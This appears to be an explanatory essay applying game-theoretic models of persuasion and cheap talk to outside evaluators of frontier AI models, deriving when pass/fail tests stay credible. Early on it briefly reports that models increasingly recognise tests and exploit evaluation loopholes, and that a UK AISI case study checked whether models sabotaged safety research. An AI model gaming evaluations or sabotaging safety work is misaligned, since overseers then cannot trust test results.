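# Pass/fail tests when the evaluator cannot commit to honest reporting

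## Tests, reports and commitment

AI developers test new models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, and outside organisations carry out some of those tests. Regulators, company boards, large customers and others then rely on the findings when they decide whether a model should be released. The outside evaluator may be the only one who sees the detailed results, and it may have reasons to slant them, such as wanting the developer's next contract or being less worried about the risk than the regulator is. In that case, should a model's release depend on a pass/fail test or on a score with many levels?

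*Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (Li and Xu, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an evaluator who is free to misreport loses nothing by using a test with only two possible results, even though a score carries more information. The argument depends on distinguishing several things that people often call "test results".

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines it more precisely as a broadly trained model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A pre-release evaluation tests such a model before the public can use it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes one. The institute gave several models, including a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus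 4.5, simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company, and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. Test results can affect how a model is released. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

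### State, result and report

The *state* is the fact that everyone would like to know. For a model awaiting release, it is the safety margin θ, which is positive if release would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse. The further θ is from zero, the clearer the case. Nobody observes θ before release, but people can estimate something close to it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes one such estimate, in which developers forecast how often a model will misbehave and later compare the forecast with the rate users actually encountered, which is known only after release.

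A *test* is a procedure, fixed and announced in advance, that turns the state into a *result*. The result depends on the state but can be a poor guide to it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. The UK institute acknowledged similar limits in its own case study. It tried only a limited set of scenarios, could not fully determine whether the models' awareness of being tested had affected the results, and examined only sabotage of safety research as a route to harm.

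The *report* is what the evaluator says the result was. It may be vaguer than the result, or kinder, or false. A mild version of this gap is part of the law in California. Under SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the results, and they may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. A reader therefore gets a text that somebody wrote about a result. (The same law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer's freedom to shade has a legal limit.)

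A result or a report can be pass/fail, which has two levels, or a *graded score*, which has more than two, such as a percentage or a five-step risk rating.

Better testing narrows the gap between the state and the test result, but not the gap between the result and the report, which is the one Li and Xu study. In their model, the evaluator can make the test as accurate as it likes at no cost, but it cannot commit to reporting the result honestly once it knows it.

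### Committing to a test, committing to an honest report

Suppose a bank will lend on an old house only after a damp survey. The bank's terms require the surveyor to press a particular meter against the ground-floor walls at twenty marked points. But she visits the house, reads the meter and writes her letter to the bank alone, and she gets most of her work from estate agents who want the sale to go through.

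The state is how wet the walls are, the result is the twenty readings, and the report is the letter. The surveyor cannot swap the meter for a cheaper one or skip the corner behind the boiler, so she has committed to the test. But she can still write "dry throughout" when the readings show damp. To commit her to an honest report as well, the bank would need something more, such as a meter that sends it each reading directly.

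In economics, commitment means that a person cannot go back on a choice later, even if she would like to. An evaluator with *full commitment* must run the announced test and report the result truthfully. An evaluator with *limited commitment* must also run the announced test, but can then report whatever it wants.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) separates full commitment into three assumptions: the audience knows which test the sender chose, the sender discloses everything she found, and she cannot fabricate or alter a finding. The surveyor satisfies only the first. The bank knows her method, but she can omit readings or make them up. Li and Xu's "limited commitment" is the same combination.

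### Full commitment: the prosecutor and the judge

The standard example of full commitment comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the just verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full outcome of the investigation.

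Among 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can get more convictions than in either case by choosing an investigation that is deliberately imprecise about innocent defendants. A guilty defendant always produces an "incriminating" result. An innocent defendant produces an "incriminating" result with probability 3/7 and a "clearing" result with probability 4/7.

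Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 get an incriminating result and 40 get an exonerating one. The 30 guilty defendants also get the incriminating result, so a judge who sees it puts the probability of guilt at exactly one half. She convicts, because the model settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor cannot get more convictions, because adding one more innocent defendant to the incriminated group would lower the probability of guilt below one half, and the judge would acquit everyone.

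The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, so she isn't fooled, but she gains nothing from it and the prosecutor gets all the benefit. She correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones. That makes 70 correct verdicts, the same number she would reach by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

The result depends heavily on the duty to report honestly, because a prosecutor who gets a clearing result would prefer to call it incriminating. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong, and list places where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Medical researchers who want to publish in a major journal must register a clinical trial before they enrol the first patient. The scheme may fail where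 nobody can observe the grading. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) apply the same numbers to a used-car dealer who promises to grade his cars this way. He then does better by failing the good ones, which he values more if he keeps them, and passing an equal number of bad ones.

### Cheap talk: why the judge stops listening

At the other extreme, the speaker has no commitment at all. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines *cheap talk* as communication that is costless, nonbinding and impossible to verify. It can still be useful, depending on whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the truth.

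Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job that suits high ability and an undemanding one that suits low ability. Suppose first that Sally would be bored in a job too easy for her and miserable in one too hard. Then she tells Rayco her true ability, and Rayco believes her because she has no reason to lie. The wrong job would hurt her as well as the company.

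Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then say "my ability is high" whether or not it is true. Rayco knows this, so it learns nothing from her claim and relies on what it already believed about her ability. In the numbers Farrell and Rabin use, the undemanding job is then worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one only 0.5, so Rayco always gives Sally the undemanding job. If her ability is high, she loses out because she cannot show that she is telling the truth.

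The same thing happens in the courtroom if the prosecutor no longer has to report honestly and nobody can check him. He announces "incriminating" in every case, so the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits everyone. The prosecutor's conviction rate drops from 60% to zero, so he would be better off if somebody could force him to be honest.

This collapse is unavoidable when the listener has two options and the speaker always wants the same one. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) lists this among the cases in which every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own part) is uninformative. But with three options, Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020) shows that a speaker with a fixed ranking can sometimes be partly believed. Farrell and Rabin explain that if Sally wants to exaggerate her ability only slightly,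 Rayco can believe rough statements from her even when it could not believe precise ones, because any exaggeration would then overstate her ability by too much to benefit her.

### Limited commitment lies between the two

An evaluator with limited commitment runs a public, binding test, as the prosecutor does, but makes an unverifiable statement, as Sally does. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, describe this arrangement as a "bridge" between the two theories. Their examples include think tanks and the research departments of banks. The public may lack access to a think tank's data or the patience to study it, and a client often cannot verify that a bank's investment advice matches what its analysts found.

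Committing to a test without committing to report its result honestly does not help the prosecutor. He can announce the blurry investigation and carry it out faithfully, but if he alone sees the result, he will call it incriminating whatever it is, so the judge will acquit. Lyu and Suen note that whenever the speaker's wishes do not depend on the state, this limited commitment leads to the same outcomes as cheap talk.

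So the public test is useful only if what the evaluator wants depends on the state. An evaluator that wants every model released, however dangerous, is in the prosecutor's position, and nobody should listen to it. But one that would rather stop a dangerous model has no wish to mislead anyone about some results. Li and Xu study a party of this second kind, which loses from a bad project, gains from a good one, and can drop the project without asking anybody. In their main example, a chief executive commissions a consulting report to persuade the board to back a business plan. The executive doesn't want a ruinous plan to go ahead, but may be satisfied with a smaller profit than the board would demand.

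### An evaluator, a model and an unknown standard

In a hypothetical example, a developer has finished a frontier model. Before testing, its safety margin θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The evaluator gains θ if the model is released, which is a loss when θ is negative, and zero if it is not. Based on these payoffs alone, the evaluator would release any model with a margin above zero, which is half of them.

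Release also needs the agreement of a second party (the regulator, board or customer). The second party is more demanding than the evaluator, but the evaluator does not know by how much. It is equally likely to be *lenient*, agreeing if the average margin given everything it has heard is at least 0.4, or *strict*, requiring at least 0.8. If both parties could see θ, a lenient second party would accept 30% of models and a strict one 10%.

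The second party never sees θ, so it judges by the average value of θ given what it hears. If it concludes from the news that θ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the average is 0.5. A lenient second party then agrees, even though a third of the models in that range fall below 0.4, and a strict one refuses. With no news, the average is 0 and both refuse.

The order of events follows Li and Xu. The evaluator publicly chooses any test, from one that reveals θ exactly to one that reveals nothing. It runs the test and sees the result in private. It then makes a report that costs nothing and that nobody can check, and either recommends release or drops the matter. If it recommends release, the second party agrees or refuses.

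The setup makes the second party's standard uncertain because a finer grade would be unnecessary if the evaluator knew that standard. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor knew the judge's standard, and he needed only two results even with full commitment. When the standard is unknown, a finer grade could separate the models that only a lenient second party should accept from those good enough for a strict one. Suppose the test shows a margin of 0.5. The evaluator wants the model released, and a lenient second party who knew the number would agree. A strict one would refuse at 0.5 but accept at 0.9, so the evaluator has a reason to report 0.9.

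## Why only two grades can be believed

An evaluator that would report 0.9 after seeing 0.5 would also report 0.9 after seeing 0.3 or 0.7. A second party that understands this will treat all three cases alike when it hears "0.9", so the extra precision of the score is wasted. Li and Xu turn this observation into a theorem. They first circulated their paper in May 2024 and revised it in February 2026. (Yingkai Li's *Working Papers* page lists it under another title, *Information Acquisition Towards Unanimous Consent*.)

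### The model

In general notation, the evaluator gains u(θ) from release and the second party gains v(θ, λ). Both get zero without release. As before, θ is the safety margin, and λ (lambda) is the second party's *type*, a number that describes how lenient it is. The second party knows λ, but the evaluator knows only how likely each value of λ is.

In the running example, u(θ) is θ. The second party gains θ + λ, where λ is −0.4 if it is lenient and −0.8 if it is strict. A lenient second party therefore breaks even at an average margin of 0.4 and a strict one at 0.8, as stated earlier.

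The moves come in the same order as before: a public choice of test, a private result s, a costless message with a proposal or a veto, and the second party's answer. A test consists of a list of possible results and a rule that gives the probability of each at every value of θ.

The second party accepts if the average of v(θ, λ), given what it has heard, is at least zero. Li and Xu assume that v rises with λ whatever the state, so any message that is good enough for a strict second party is good enough for a lenient one. The evaluator can therefore rank its messages by the probability of acceptance alone. It can't get around this ranking by announcing a failing result and proposing release anyway, because the second party refuses such a proposal in the equilibrium Li and Xu consider.

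A test is *trustworthy* if, whatever the result, the evaluator can't do better by misreporting it.

### The proof

Lyu and Suen explain why, in their model, it is enough to study trustworthy tests even though the evaluator can lie. Anything the evaluator can achieve by concealing results, it can also achieve by choosing a coarser test and reporting the result honestly. Suppose an evaluator runs a test with the results "poor", "good" and "excellent", and says "good" after either of the last two. It could instead have run a test that lumps "good" and "excellent" together, and reported the result honestly. The second party would hear the same words about the same models and make the same decisions. Li and Xu rely on the same argument.

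Now suppose the evaluator has seen the result s and is considering whether to report s′. If it expects to lose from release, it drops the project and gets zero whatever it says. If it expects to gain, it proposes release, and its expected payoff is

E[u(θ) | s] × Pr[s′ is accepted].

The evaluator's expected payoff is the average gain from release, given what the evaluator saw, multiplied by the chance that the second party agrees, given what the evaluator reports. The report affects only that chance, so an evaluator with mildly good news and one with excellent news both want to send the report most likely to win acceptance.

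Suppose the evaluator would propose release after either of two results, "good" or "excellent". If "excellent" persuades more types of second party than "good" does, the evaluator will say "excellent" in both cases, and the test is not trustworthy. A trustworthy test can contain both results only if they persuade exactly the same types.

But then the evaluator doesn't need both results. A type that accepts after either result expects to gain from accepting in each case, so it also expects to gain if it learns only that one of the two occurred. A type that refuses after either result would still refuse. The evaluator can therefore merge the two into a single "pass" and release the same models with the same agreement.

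The evaluator drops the project after every bad result, so it loses nothing by merging these results into a single "fail". After a "fail", it still expects a loss from releasing the model, so it still drops the project. It can also count as a "fail" any result after which it expects to gain exactly zero from release, because it loses nothing by dropping the model in that case.

That leaves at most two results, one that leads to a proposal and one that doesn't. The evaluator can therefore use a binary test "without loss of optimality" (Li and Xu, Theorem 1).

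Limited commitment alone does not produce the two-grade limit. In Lyu and Suen's model, the audience picks from any finite number of actions, and the speaker may prefer different actions in different states. They find that the speaker needs at most as many test results as there are states, which is two only if there are two states. *Persuasion without ex-post commitment* (Kreutzkamp and Lou, 2025) describes a more general trade-off, in which better information lets a speaker communicate more precisely but makes its messages less credible. This trade-off is extreme in Li and Xu's model because the evaluator wants the same thing after good news of any strength, so it never has a reason to use a less persuasive message.

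### Three grades in the running example

Suppose first that the evaluator must report honestly. It then chooses a test with three grades, divided at margins of 0.2 and 0.6.

| Grade | Margin | Share of models | Average margin | Who agrees to release | Evaluator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6 to 1 | 20% | 0.8 | Lenient and strict | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.2 to 0.6 | 20% | 0.4 | Lenient only | 0.2 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.04 |
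| Bottom | −1 to 0.2 | 60% | −0.4 | Nobody | 0 |

The total is 0.20. No honest test does better, however many grades it has, as a short calculation shows. For each model in a group, the evaluator earns nothing if the group's average margin is below 0.4, half the average if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the full average if it is 0.8 or more.

Let p(θ) be zero for θ up to 0.2, θ − 0.2 from there to 0.6, and 2θ − 0.8 above 0.6. The evaluator earns at most p(θ) per model from a group whose average margin is θ. Because the slope of p never falls as θ rises, p at a group's average margin is at most the average of p within the group. So however a test groups the models, the evaluator earns no more per model from each group than the average of p in that group. The average of p across all models is 0.20, so the evaluator can earn at most 0.20 per model with any test.

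The evaluator can't get past this ceiling by offering several tests and letting the second party choose among them. *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021) reports earlier proofs that such menus add nothing when a single audience has two options and the designer must report honestly.

Suppose the evaluator has no duty to be honest. A middle-grade model has an average margin of 0.4, so the evaluator wants it released. The second party has a one in two chance of agreeing if the report is "middle", but is certain to agree if the report is "top" and it believes the report. The evaluator therefore reports "top" for both middle-grade and top-grade models. If a strict second party kept believing these reports, the evaluator would earn 0.24, more than any honest test allows. But the second party knows the evaluator's incentives and works out that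 "top" now covers every margin from 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.6. That average is enough for a lenient second party but not for a strict one, so the evaluator earns 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.12.

A binary test does better. Suppose a model passes if its margin is at least 0.6. Passing models average 0.8, so both types accept, and the evaluator earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The evaluator also has no reason to lie about a failure. Failing models average −0.2, and the evaluator knows only that the model failed, so it would rather drop the project than report a pass.

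No other binary test pays more. To satisfy a strict second party, the passing group must average at least 0.8, and the largest such group starts at 0.6. If the evaluator gives up on the strict type, it can do no better than to pass every model with a positive margin, which pays 0.5 × 0.5 × ½ = 0.125. (The next section takes up the choice of cut-off, and why the evaluator gains by learning less.)

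Under the honest three-grade test, an average of 30 out of every 100 models are released: all 20 in the top grade and half of the 20 in the middle grade. When the grades are misreported, 20 are released, with an average margin of 0.6. Under the binary test, 20 are also released, but with an average margin of 0.8.

The middle grade would be worth 0.04 to the evaluator because it would allow the release of some models that a lenient second party would be content with. An evaluator that can't commit to honest reporting can't get that 0.04, and if it uses the three-grade test anyway, it loses another 0.04.

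### Other tests can be equally good

"Without loss of optimality" means that no other test gives the evaluator a higher payoff, though another test may give the same one. The claim is only about the evaluator's payoff, not about what is best for the second party or the public.

In the running example, the evaluator could split the failures into "serious failure" for margins below −0.8 and "failure" for margins between −0.8 and 0.6. Margins average −0.9 in the first group and −0.1 in the second, so the evaluator would drop the project in both cases and has no reason to report one as the other. Its payoff is still 0.16. This three-grade test could be more useful to a developer, who would learn which models are furthest from ready.

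The evaluator can grade failures only so finely. If it split them at zero, the models with margins between 0 and 0.6 would average 0.3. The evaluator would want those models released, so it would report them as passes, and a strict second party would stop accepting passes.

Even passes can carry more than one label, as long as the labels make no difference to acceptance. The evaluator could give margins of 0.7 to 0.9 one label and the rest of the passing range another. Both groups average 0.8, so both types of second party accept either label. The evaluator can't sustain two passing grades if one is more persuasive than the other. A policy that requires graded scores for failing models and a plain "pass" for the others would be consistent with the theorem.

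### When two results would be enough anyway

In some cases, pass/fail tests have a simpler justification that does not depend on dishonesty. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, survey models in which a designer commits to providing information truthfully. They explain that a message matters only through the action it leads to, so we can label each message with that action. Li and Xu call this the *recommendation principle*. If a single second party has a known standard and can only accept or refuse, two messages ("accept" and "refuse") are enough.

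When the second party's standard is unknown, a recommendation has to cover every type the second party might be. Bergemann and Morris describe it as a list with one action for each type. With two types there are four possible lists: both accept, both refuse, only the lenient one accepts, or only the strict one accepts. The last can't occur in the running example, because whatever satisfies a strict second party also satisfies a lenient one. The other three correspond to the top, bottom and middle grades in the table.

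The number of lists doubles with each added type, so ten types give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the types run in order from strict to lenient, only 11 of these lists can occur, which is still far more than two. An honest evaluator may find all 11 grades useful. Candogan and Strack study honest tests for an audience with private information and more general choices, and find that the best tests may group together models from separate ranges of the scale, with one group nested inside a gap in another. The theorem adds that an evaluator that cannot commit to honesty needs only two grades.

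Forcing the evaluator to report honestly adds nothing if the second party's standard is public. Suppose the evaluator knows whether the second party is lenient or strict before it designs the test. If the second party is lenient, the evaluator passes every model with a margin above zero. The margins of these models average 0.5, the second party accepts, and the evaluator earns 0.25. If the second party is strict, the evaluator sets the cut-off at 0.6 and earns 0.16. The two cases are equally likely, so it earns 0.205 on average, slightly more than the 0.20 it could earn from honest grading without knowing the standard. The second party can trust both tests without anyone forcing the evaluator to be honest.

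A regulator that publishes a fixed standard can therefore get much of the benefit of a duty of honest reporting. Publication does not help, however, if the evaluator would rather release a typical failing model than stop it. If all margins were between 0 and 1, for example, the evaluator would gain from every release and would report a pass whatever the test result.

Li and Xu suggest that their theorem may explain why real tests so often take a pass/fail form, and mention consulting reports that end with a clear recommendation on a business plan. This is plausible, but the pass/fail form is weak evidence for it. When the second party's standard is well known, the recommendation principle predicts a pass/fail test even from a perfectly honest evaluator. The two explanations' predictions differ only when that standard is uncertain. In that case, a graded report that the audience takes at face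 value would count against Li and Xu's explanation, unless something keeps the evaluator honest.

The standard can also be uncertain because several parties have to agree. Li and Xu show that if release needs everyone's consent, the evaluator can treat the group as a single second party with the strictest member's standard. Suppose a regulator and a board must both agree, and each is independently lenient or strict with equal chance. Both are then lenient with probability ¼. The honest three-grade test yields 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.4 × ¼ = 0.18, while the binary test still yields 0.16. The advantage of honest grading has halved, because a middle grade is useful only when every party is lenient, and it shrinks further as more parties are added.

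### The premises

Whether the theorem applies to a real evaluation depends on the following assumptions.

1. **Binding test.** The second party knows which test the evaluator chose, and knows that the evaluator ran it as announced.
2. **Free choice of test.** The evaluator can choose any test at no cost, including one that keeps finer results from itself.
3. **Cheap talk.** The evaluator alone sees the result. Misreporting costs it nothing, and the second party can check no part of the report.
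4. **Fixed stakes.** The evaluator's gain from release depends only on the state. It doesn't depend on what the evaluator reported or on the second party's type.
5. **Veto.** The evaluator can drop the project on its own, and gets zero if it does.
6. **Yes or no.** The second party can only accept or refuse. (Li and Xu's Proposition 2 relaxes this under some conditions.)
7. **Ordered standards.** Types run from strict to lenient, and any news that satisfies a stricter type satisfies a more lenient one. The second party's type is also unrelated to the state.
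8. **A single occasion.** There is one evaluator, one test and one decision, with no later dealings between the parties.
9. **Favourable equilibrium.** Both parties start with the same beliefs about the state and, where several equilibria are possible, play the one that is best for the evaluator. Without this premise they could also end up in an equilibrium in which the second party ignores every report.

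Several of these premises matter more than they seem to. Premise 7, for instance, fails if second parties differ in what they worry about and not just in how cautious they are. Suppose the customer is equally likely to be a bank, which fears that a model will leak data, or a pharmacy, which fears bad medical advice. Each refuses a model unless the test has ruled out the problem it fears. Of every ten models, four are safe only with data, four are safe only with advice, and two are safe with neither. The evaluator gains 1 from releasing a model of either partly safe kind.

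A test with the results "safe with data", "safe with advice" and "neither" is now trustworthy. Each favourable result has a one in two chance of acceptance, so the evaluator gains nothing by reporting one in place of the other. It earns 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. If it merged them into "safe in one respect", both customers would refuse. A binary test that certifies only one kind of safety would earn at most 0.4 × ½ = 0.2. The evaluator earns more with three results than with two, even though it is free to lie, because customers don't all prefer the same favourable result.

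### An evaluator that cannot stop a release

Premise 5 is doubtful for many outside evaluators. A testing organisation that only delivers a report cannot drop the project, because somebody else makes that decision after reading the report. Li and Xu's theorem does not cover this case. The following argument extends their proof and is not a result from their paper.

The second party now makes a yes/no decision after every report, including an unfavourable one. If the evaluator has seen s and sends a message m, its expected payoff is E[u(θ) | s] multiplied by the chance that the second party accepts after m. When the evaluator expects to gain from release, it sends the message most likely to win acceptance, just as before. When it expects to lose, it can no longer stop the release itself, so it sends the message least likely to win acceptance. It is willing to send a message with an intermediate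 chance of acceptance only if its expected gain from release is exactly zero, because then every message gives it the same expected payoff.

So without a veto, the evaluator still uses only the most and the least persuasive messages, except when it is indifferent. Lyu and Suen, whose audience always decides alone, show that no information gets through if the two sides' gains move in opposite directions. For a yes/no decision, this happens when a change in the state makes release more attractive to the evaluator but less attractive to the second party, even if both sides agree about what to do in one of the states.

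In the running example, losing the veto makes no difference, because the failing models average −0.2 and both types of second party would refuse them anyway. The same is true whenever the second party would refuse every group of models that the evaluator would want to drop. A strict regulator paired with a slightly optimistic evaluator meets this condition, so premise 5 is harmless in that case.

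Whether the evaluator has a veto matters if the second party may be more eager to release than the evaluator is. Suppose the evaluator has no veto and the second party is a customer who is equally likely to be strict, accepting models only if their average margin is at least 0.8, or hurried, accepting them if it is at least −0.7. With a single cut-off at 0.6, both types accept the passing models, which gives the evaluator an expected gain of 0.16. But the hurried customer also accepts the failing models, which reduces that gain by 0.8 × 0.2 × ½ = 0.08, leaving 0.08. The evaluator's best binary test has a cut-off just below −0.4. The hurried customer then rejects the failing models and accepts the rest, the strict customer rejects everything, and the evaluator's expected gain is about 0.105.

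Three grades do better, earning the evaluator 0.16 even though it is free to lie. With cuts at −0.6 and 0.6, both customers accept the top grade, which averages 0.8, and refuse the bottom grade, which averages −0.8. Only the hurried customer accepts the middle grade. Releases in that grade average zero, so the evaluator neither gains nor loses from them and has no reason to misreport them.

The evaluator designs the test, so it can place the cuts to make the average exactly zero. But if releasing a middle-grade model is worth even slightly more to the evaluator than the customer supposes, the evaluator will report "top" instead, and the strict customer will no longer have a reason to believe a top grade. With a veto, the evaluator doesn't need this exact balance. It can use the simple cut-off at 0.6, drop every model that fails, and earn the same 0.16 from two grades.

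## A pass/fail test compared with a pass/fail report

The 0.16 in the running example depends on the evaluator not knowing how close a failed model came to passing. If the evaluator runs the test with the cut-off at 0.6 but also sees the exact margin, it will report a pass for every failed model with a margin above zero, because it would gain from releasing each of them.

Both types of second party know the evaluator's incentives, so they take "pass" to mean any margin above zero. Those margins average 0.5, so only a lenient second party agrees, and the evaluator earns 0.5 × 0.5 × ½ = 0.125. If both types still trusted its passes, it would earn 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

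The two-grade theorem is therefore about what the evaluator learns as well as what it reports. A *binary test* can produce only two results, so the evaluator has no finer information to hide, whereas a *binary report* is a pass/fail statement by an evaluator who has seen more. The second party hears "pass" or "fail" in both cases, but the words mean different things.

| What the evaluator sees | What "pass" means | Who agrees | Released, per 100 models | Average margin of those released | Evaluator's gain |
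|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | Above 0 | Lenient only | 25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Pass or fail | Above 0.6 | Lenient and strict | 20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Under limited commitment, the evaluator has to build the cut-off into the test, because announcing it in advance does not make a pass/fail report credible. "We will report a pass only above 0.6" is a promise about reporting, and the evaluator is not bound by it.

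### Committing to learn less

The evaluator in this model does better by choosing not to learn the exact margin, even though learning it is free (Li and Xu, Corollary 1). A fully informed evaluator proposes release wherever u(θ) is zero or more. If that group is too weak to convince the second parties the evaluator wants to convince, the evaluator gains by committing to know less.

*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example of the same effect. A seller has an artwork that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a bad fake. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying either fake. The seller gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 from selling a bad fake because that will eventually ruin her reputation.

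If the seller is an expert who can tell all three apart, she will call the good fakes originals. A buyer who believed her would get a fake half the time and lose 2 on average, so he never buys. Now suppose she knows from her source whether the work is a fake but can't judge how good a fake it is. She would then lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so she doesn't want to. The buyer can believe her when she says "original", and each of them gains ⅓ on average.

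Arieli and colleagues prove that if restricting what the sender learns makes the sender better off, it leaves the receiver at least as well off. Their result applies when the receiver has two options and no private information. The running example is consistent with it, since a lenient second party gains 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.05 from the binary report and 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08 from the binary test, and a strict one gets zero from both.

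But the guarantee can fail when the evaluator doesn't know the second party's standard. Suppose the lenient type needed an average margin of only 0.1. The evaluator would still set the cut-off at 0.6 to persuade the strict type. The lenient type would then gain 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, compared with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 under the binary report. It gains less because the evaluator holds back models the lenient type would have wanted.

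None of this works unless the second party knows that the evaluator could not have seen the margin. An evaluator whose passes are trusted would gain 0.09 by secretly looking (0.25 instead of 0.16). *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes a related difficulty for a sender who learns in secret. In one of its examples, giving the sender a way to prove very good news makes her worse off, because she cannot commit to staying uninformed and her audience no longer believes her when she claims to know nothing.

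### What the best test looks like

Li and Xu's Theorem 2 reduces the evaluator's problem to a choice between two sets of states. States in the "propose" set produce a pass, and the evaluator proposes release. All other states are in the "null" set, and the evaluator drops the project. The evaluator picks the propose set that maximises

E[u(θ) if θ is in the propose set, and 0 otherwise] × Pr[the second party accepts],

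subject to the condition that

E[u(θ) | θ is in the null set] ≤ 0.

The condition keeps the evaluator honest, because an evaluator that expected to gain from release after a null result would report a pass. The matching condition for passes, that the evaluator expects to gain from releasing them, needs no separate statement, because an evaluator that expected a loss could always do better by proposing nothing.

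In the running example the failing models average −0.2, so the condition holds. It is more likely to fail when models are better overall. Suppose margins ran evenly from −0.5 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. A strict second party would still need a cut-off of 0.6, but the failing models would now average +0.05, and the evaluator would want to release them. To bring that average down to zero, the evaluator would have to lower the cut-off to 0.5. Passing models would then average 0.75, and the strict second party would refuse them.

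No other binary test gets around this. The evaluator can win over only the lenient type, and the best it can earn is about 0.167 by passing everything above zero. An evaluator bound to report honestly could have kept the cut-off at 0.6 and earned 0.213. So a stronger field of models can make an unsupervised evaluator less believable. (A bias towards release has a similar effect, which the next section examines.)

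The condition also determines how much the evaluator can safely know. In the original example, it could see the exact margin of every model that passes, because all of those margins are above 0.6. It would want to release these models anyway, and its only report for them is "pass". It could also know which models earned the "serious failure" grade described earlier. Knowledge of near misses is dangerous. If the test separates a band of near misses from the other failures, that band must extend from 0.6 down to −0.6 or lower, so that its average is no higher than zero.

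This is awkward for a developer that wants to use the test to improve its model, because near misses are the easiest failures to fix and they are the ones the evaluator must not learn about.

### Where the cut-off falls

Li and Xu's Theorem 3 applies when the parties rank the states in the same order. They do in the running example, where everyone prefers a larger safety margin. In such cases, the best test is a *threshold test*, which passes every state above a single cut-off. Suppose a test passed some models with margins near 0.6 and failed an equal number near 0.9. Swapping the two groups would increase the evaluator's gain and raise the average margin among the models that the second party is told have passed. It would also lower the average among failures, which would make the evaluator less tempted to lie.

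A threshold test also passes as many models as possible for a given average margin among those that pass. A test that passed only models with margins between 0.7 and 0.9 would satisfy the strict second party just as well as the cut-off at 0.6, since the passing models average 0.8 under both tests. But it would pass 10% of models instead of 20%, and the evaluator would earn 0.08 instead of 0.16.

The cut-off of 0.6 does not match any party's own standard. Half the passing models have margins between 0.6 and 0.8, and a strict second party would refuse each of them if it could see the margin. It accepts them because it sees only that they passed, and the other passing models have higher margins.

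The best cut-off can also jump from 0.6 to 0 as a strict second party becomes less likely. A cut-off of 0.6 gives the evaluator a payoff of 0.16 whether the second party is strict or lenient. A cut-off of 0 gives it 0.25 if the second party is lenient and nothing if the second party is strict. So if the chance of a strict second party is below 36%, the evaluator does better by passing every model above 0. A fully informed evaluator would pass the same models, and in that case a binary report is as good as a binary test.

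When the two parties rank the states in opposite orders, a single cut-off may no longer be best. The best test may instead pass only a middle interval of states, or only the two tails (Theorem 4). Li and Xu's example is a contractor who offers to do a job for a fixed price. Hidden complications cost the contractor money, but if there are none, the owner would have done better to find a cheaper solution.

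Two invented jobs show why. Each could involve any of three equally likely amounts of hidden work, and the owner accepts if he at least breaks even on average.

| Job | Hidden work | Contractor's gain | Owner's gain | Share the best test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Little | 2 | −4 | 25% |
| A | Some | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A | A lot | −4 | 2 | 0% |
| B | Little | 4 | −2 | 100% |
| B | Some | −1 | −1 | 0% |
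| B | A lot | −2 | 4 | 50% |

In job A, both sides like the middle case. The contractor passes all of it and as many easy jobs as the owner will tolerate. In job B, both sides dislike the middle case. The contractor passes all the easy jobs and enough difficult ones to compensate the owner.

The same rule produces all these shapes. The evaluator passes a state if a weighted sum of its own gain and the gain of the strictest type it is trying to win over is positive. In the running example, the weights are 1 and 3, so a model passes if θ + 3(θ − 0.8) ≥ 0, which means θ ≥ 0.6. When both gains rise with θ, the sum crosses zero only once. When one rises and the other falls, the sum can have a hump or a dip in the middle.

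### The lemon-detecting test

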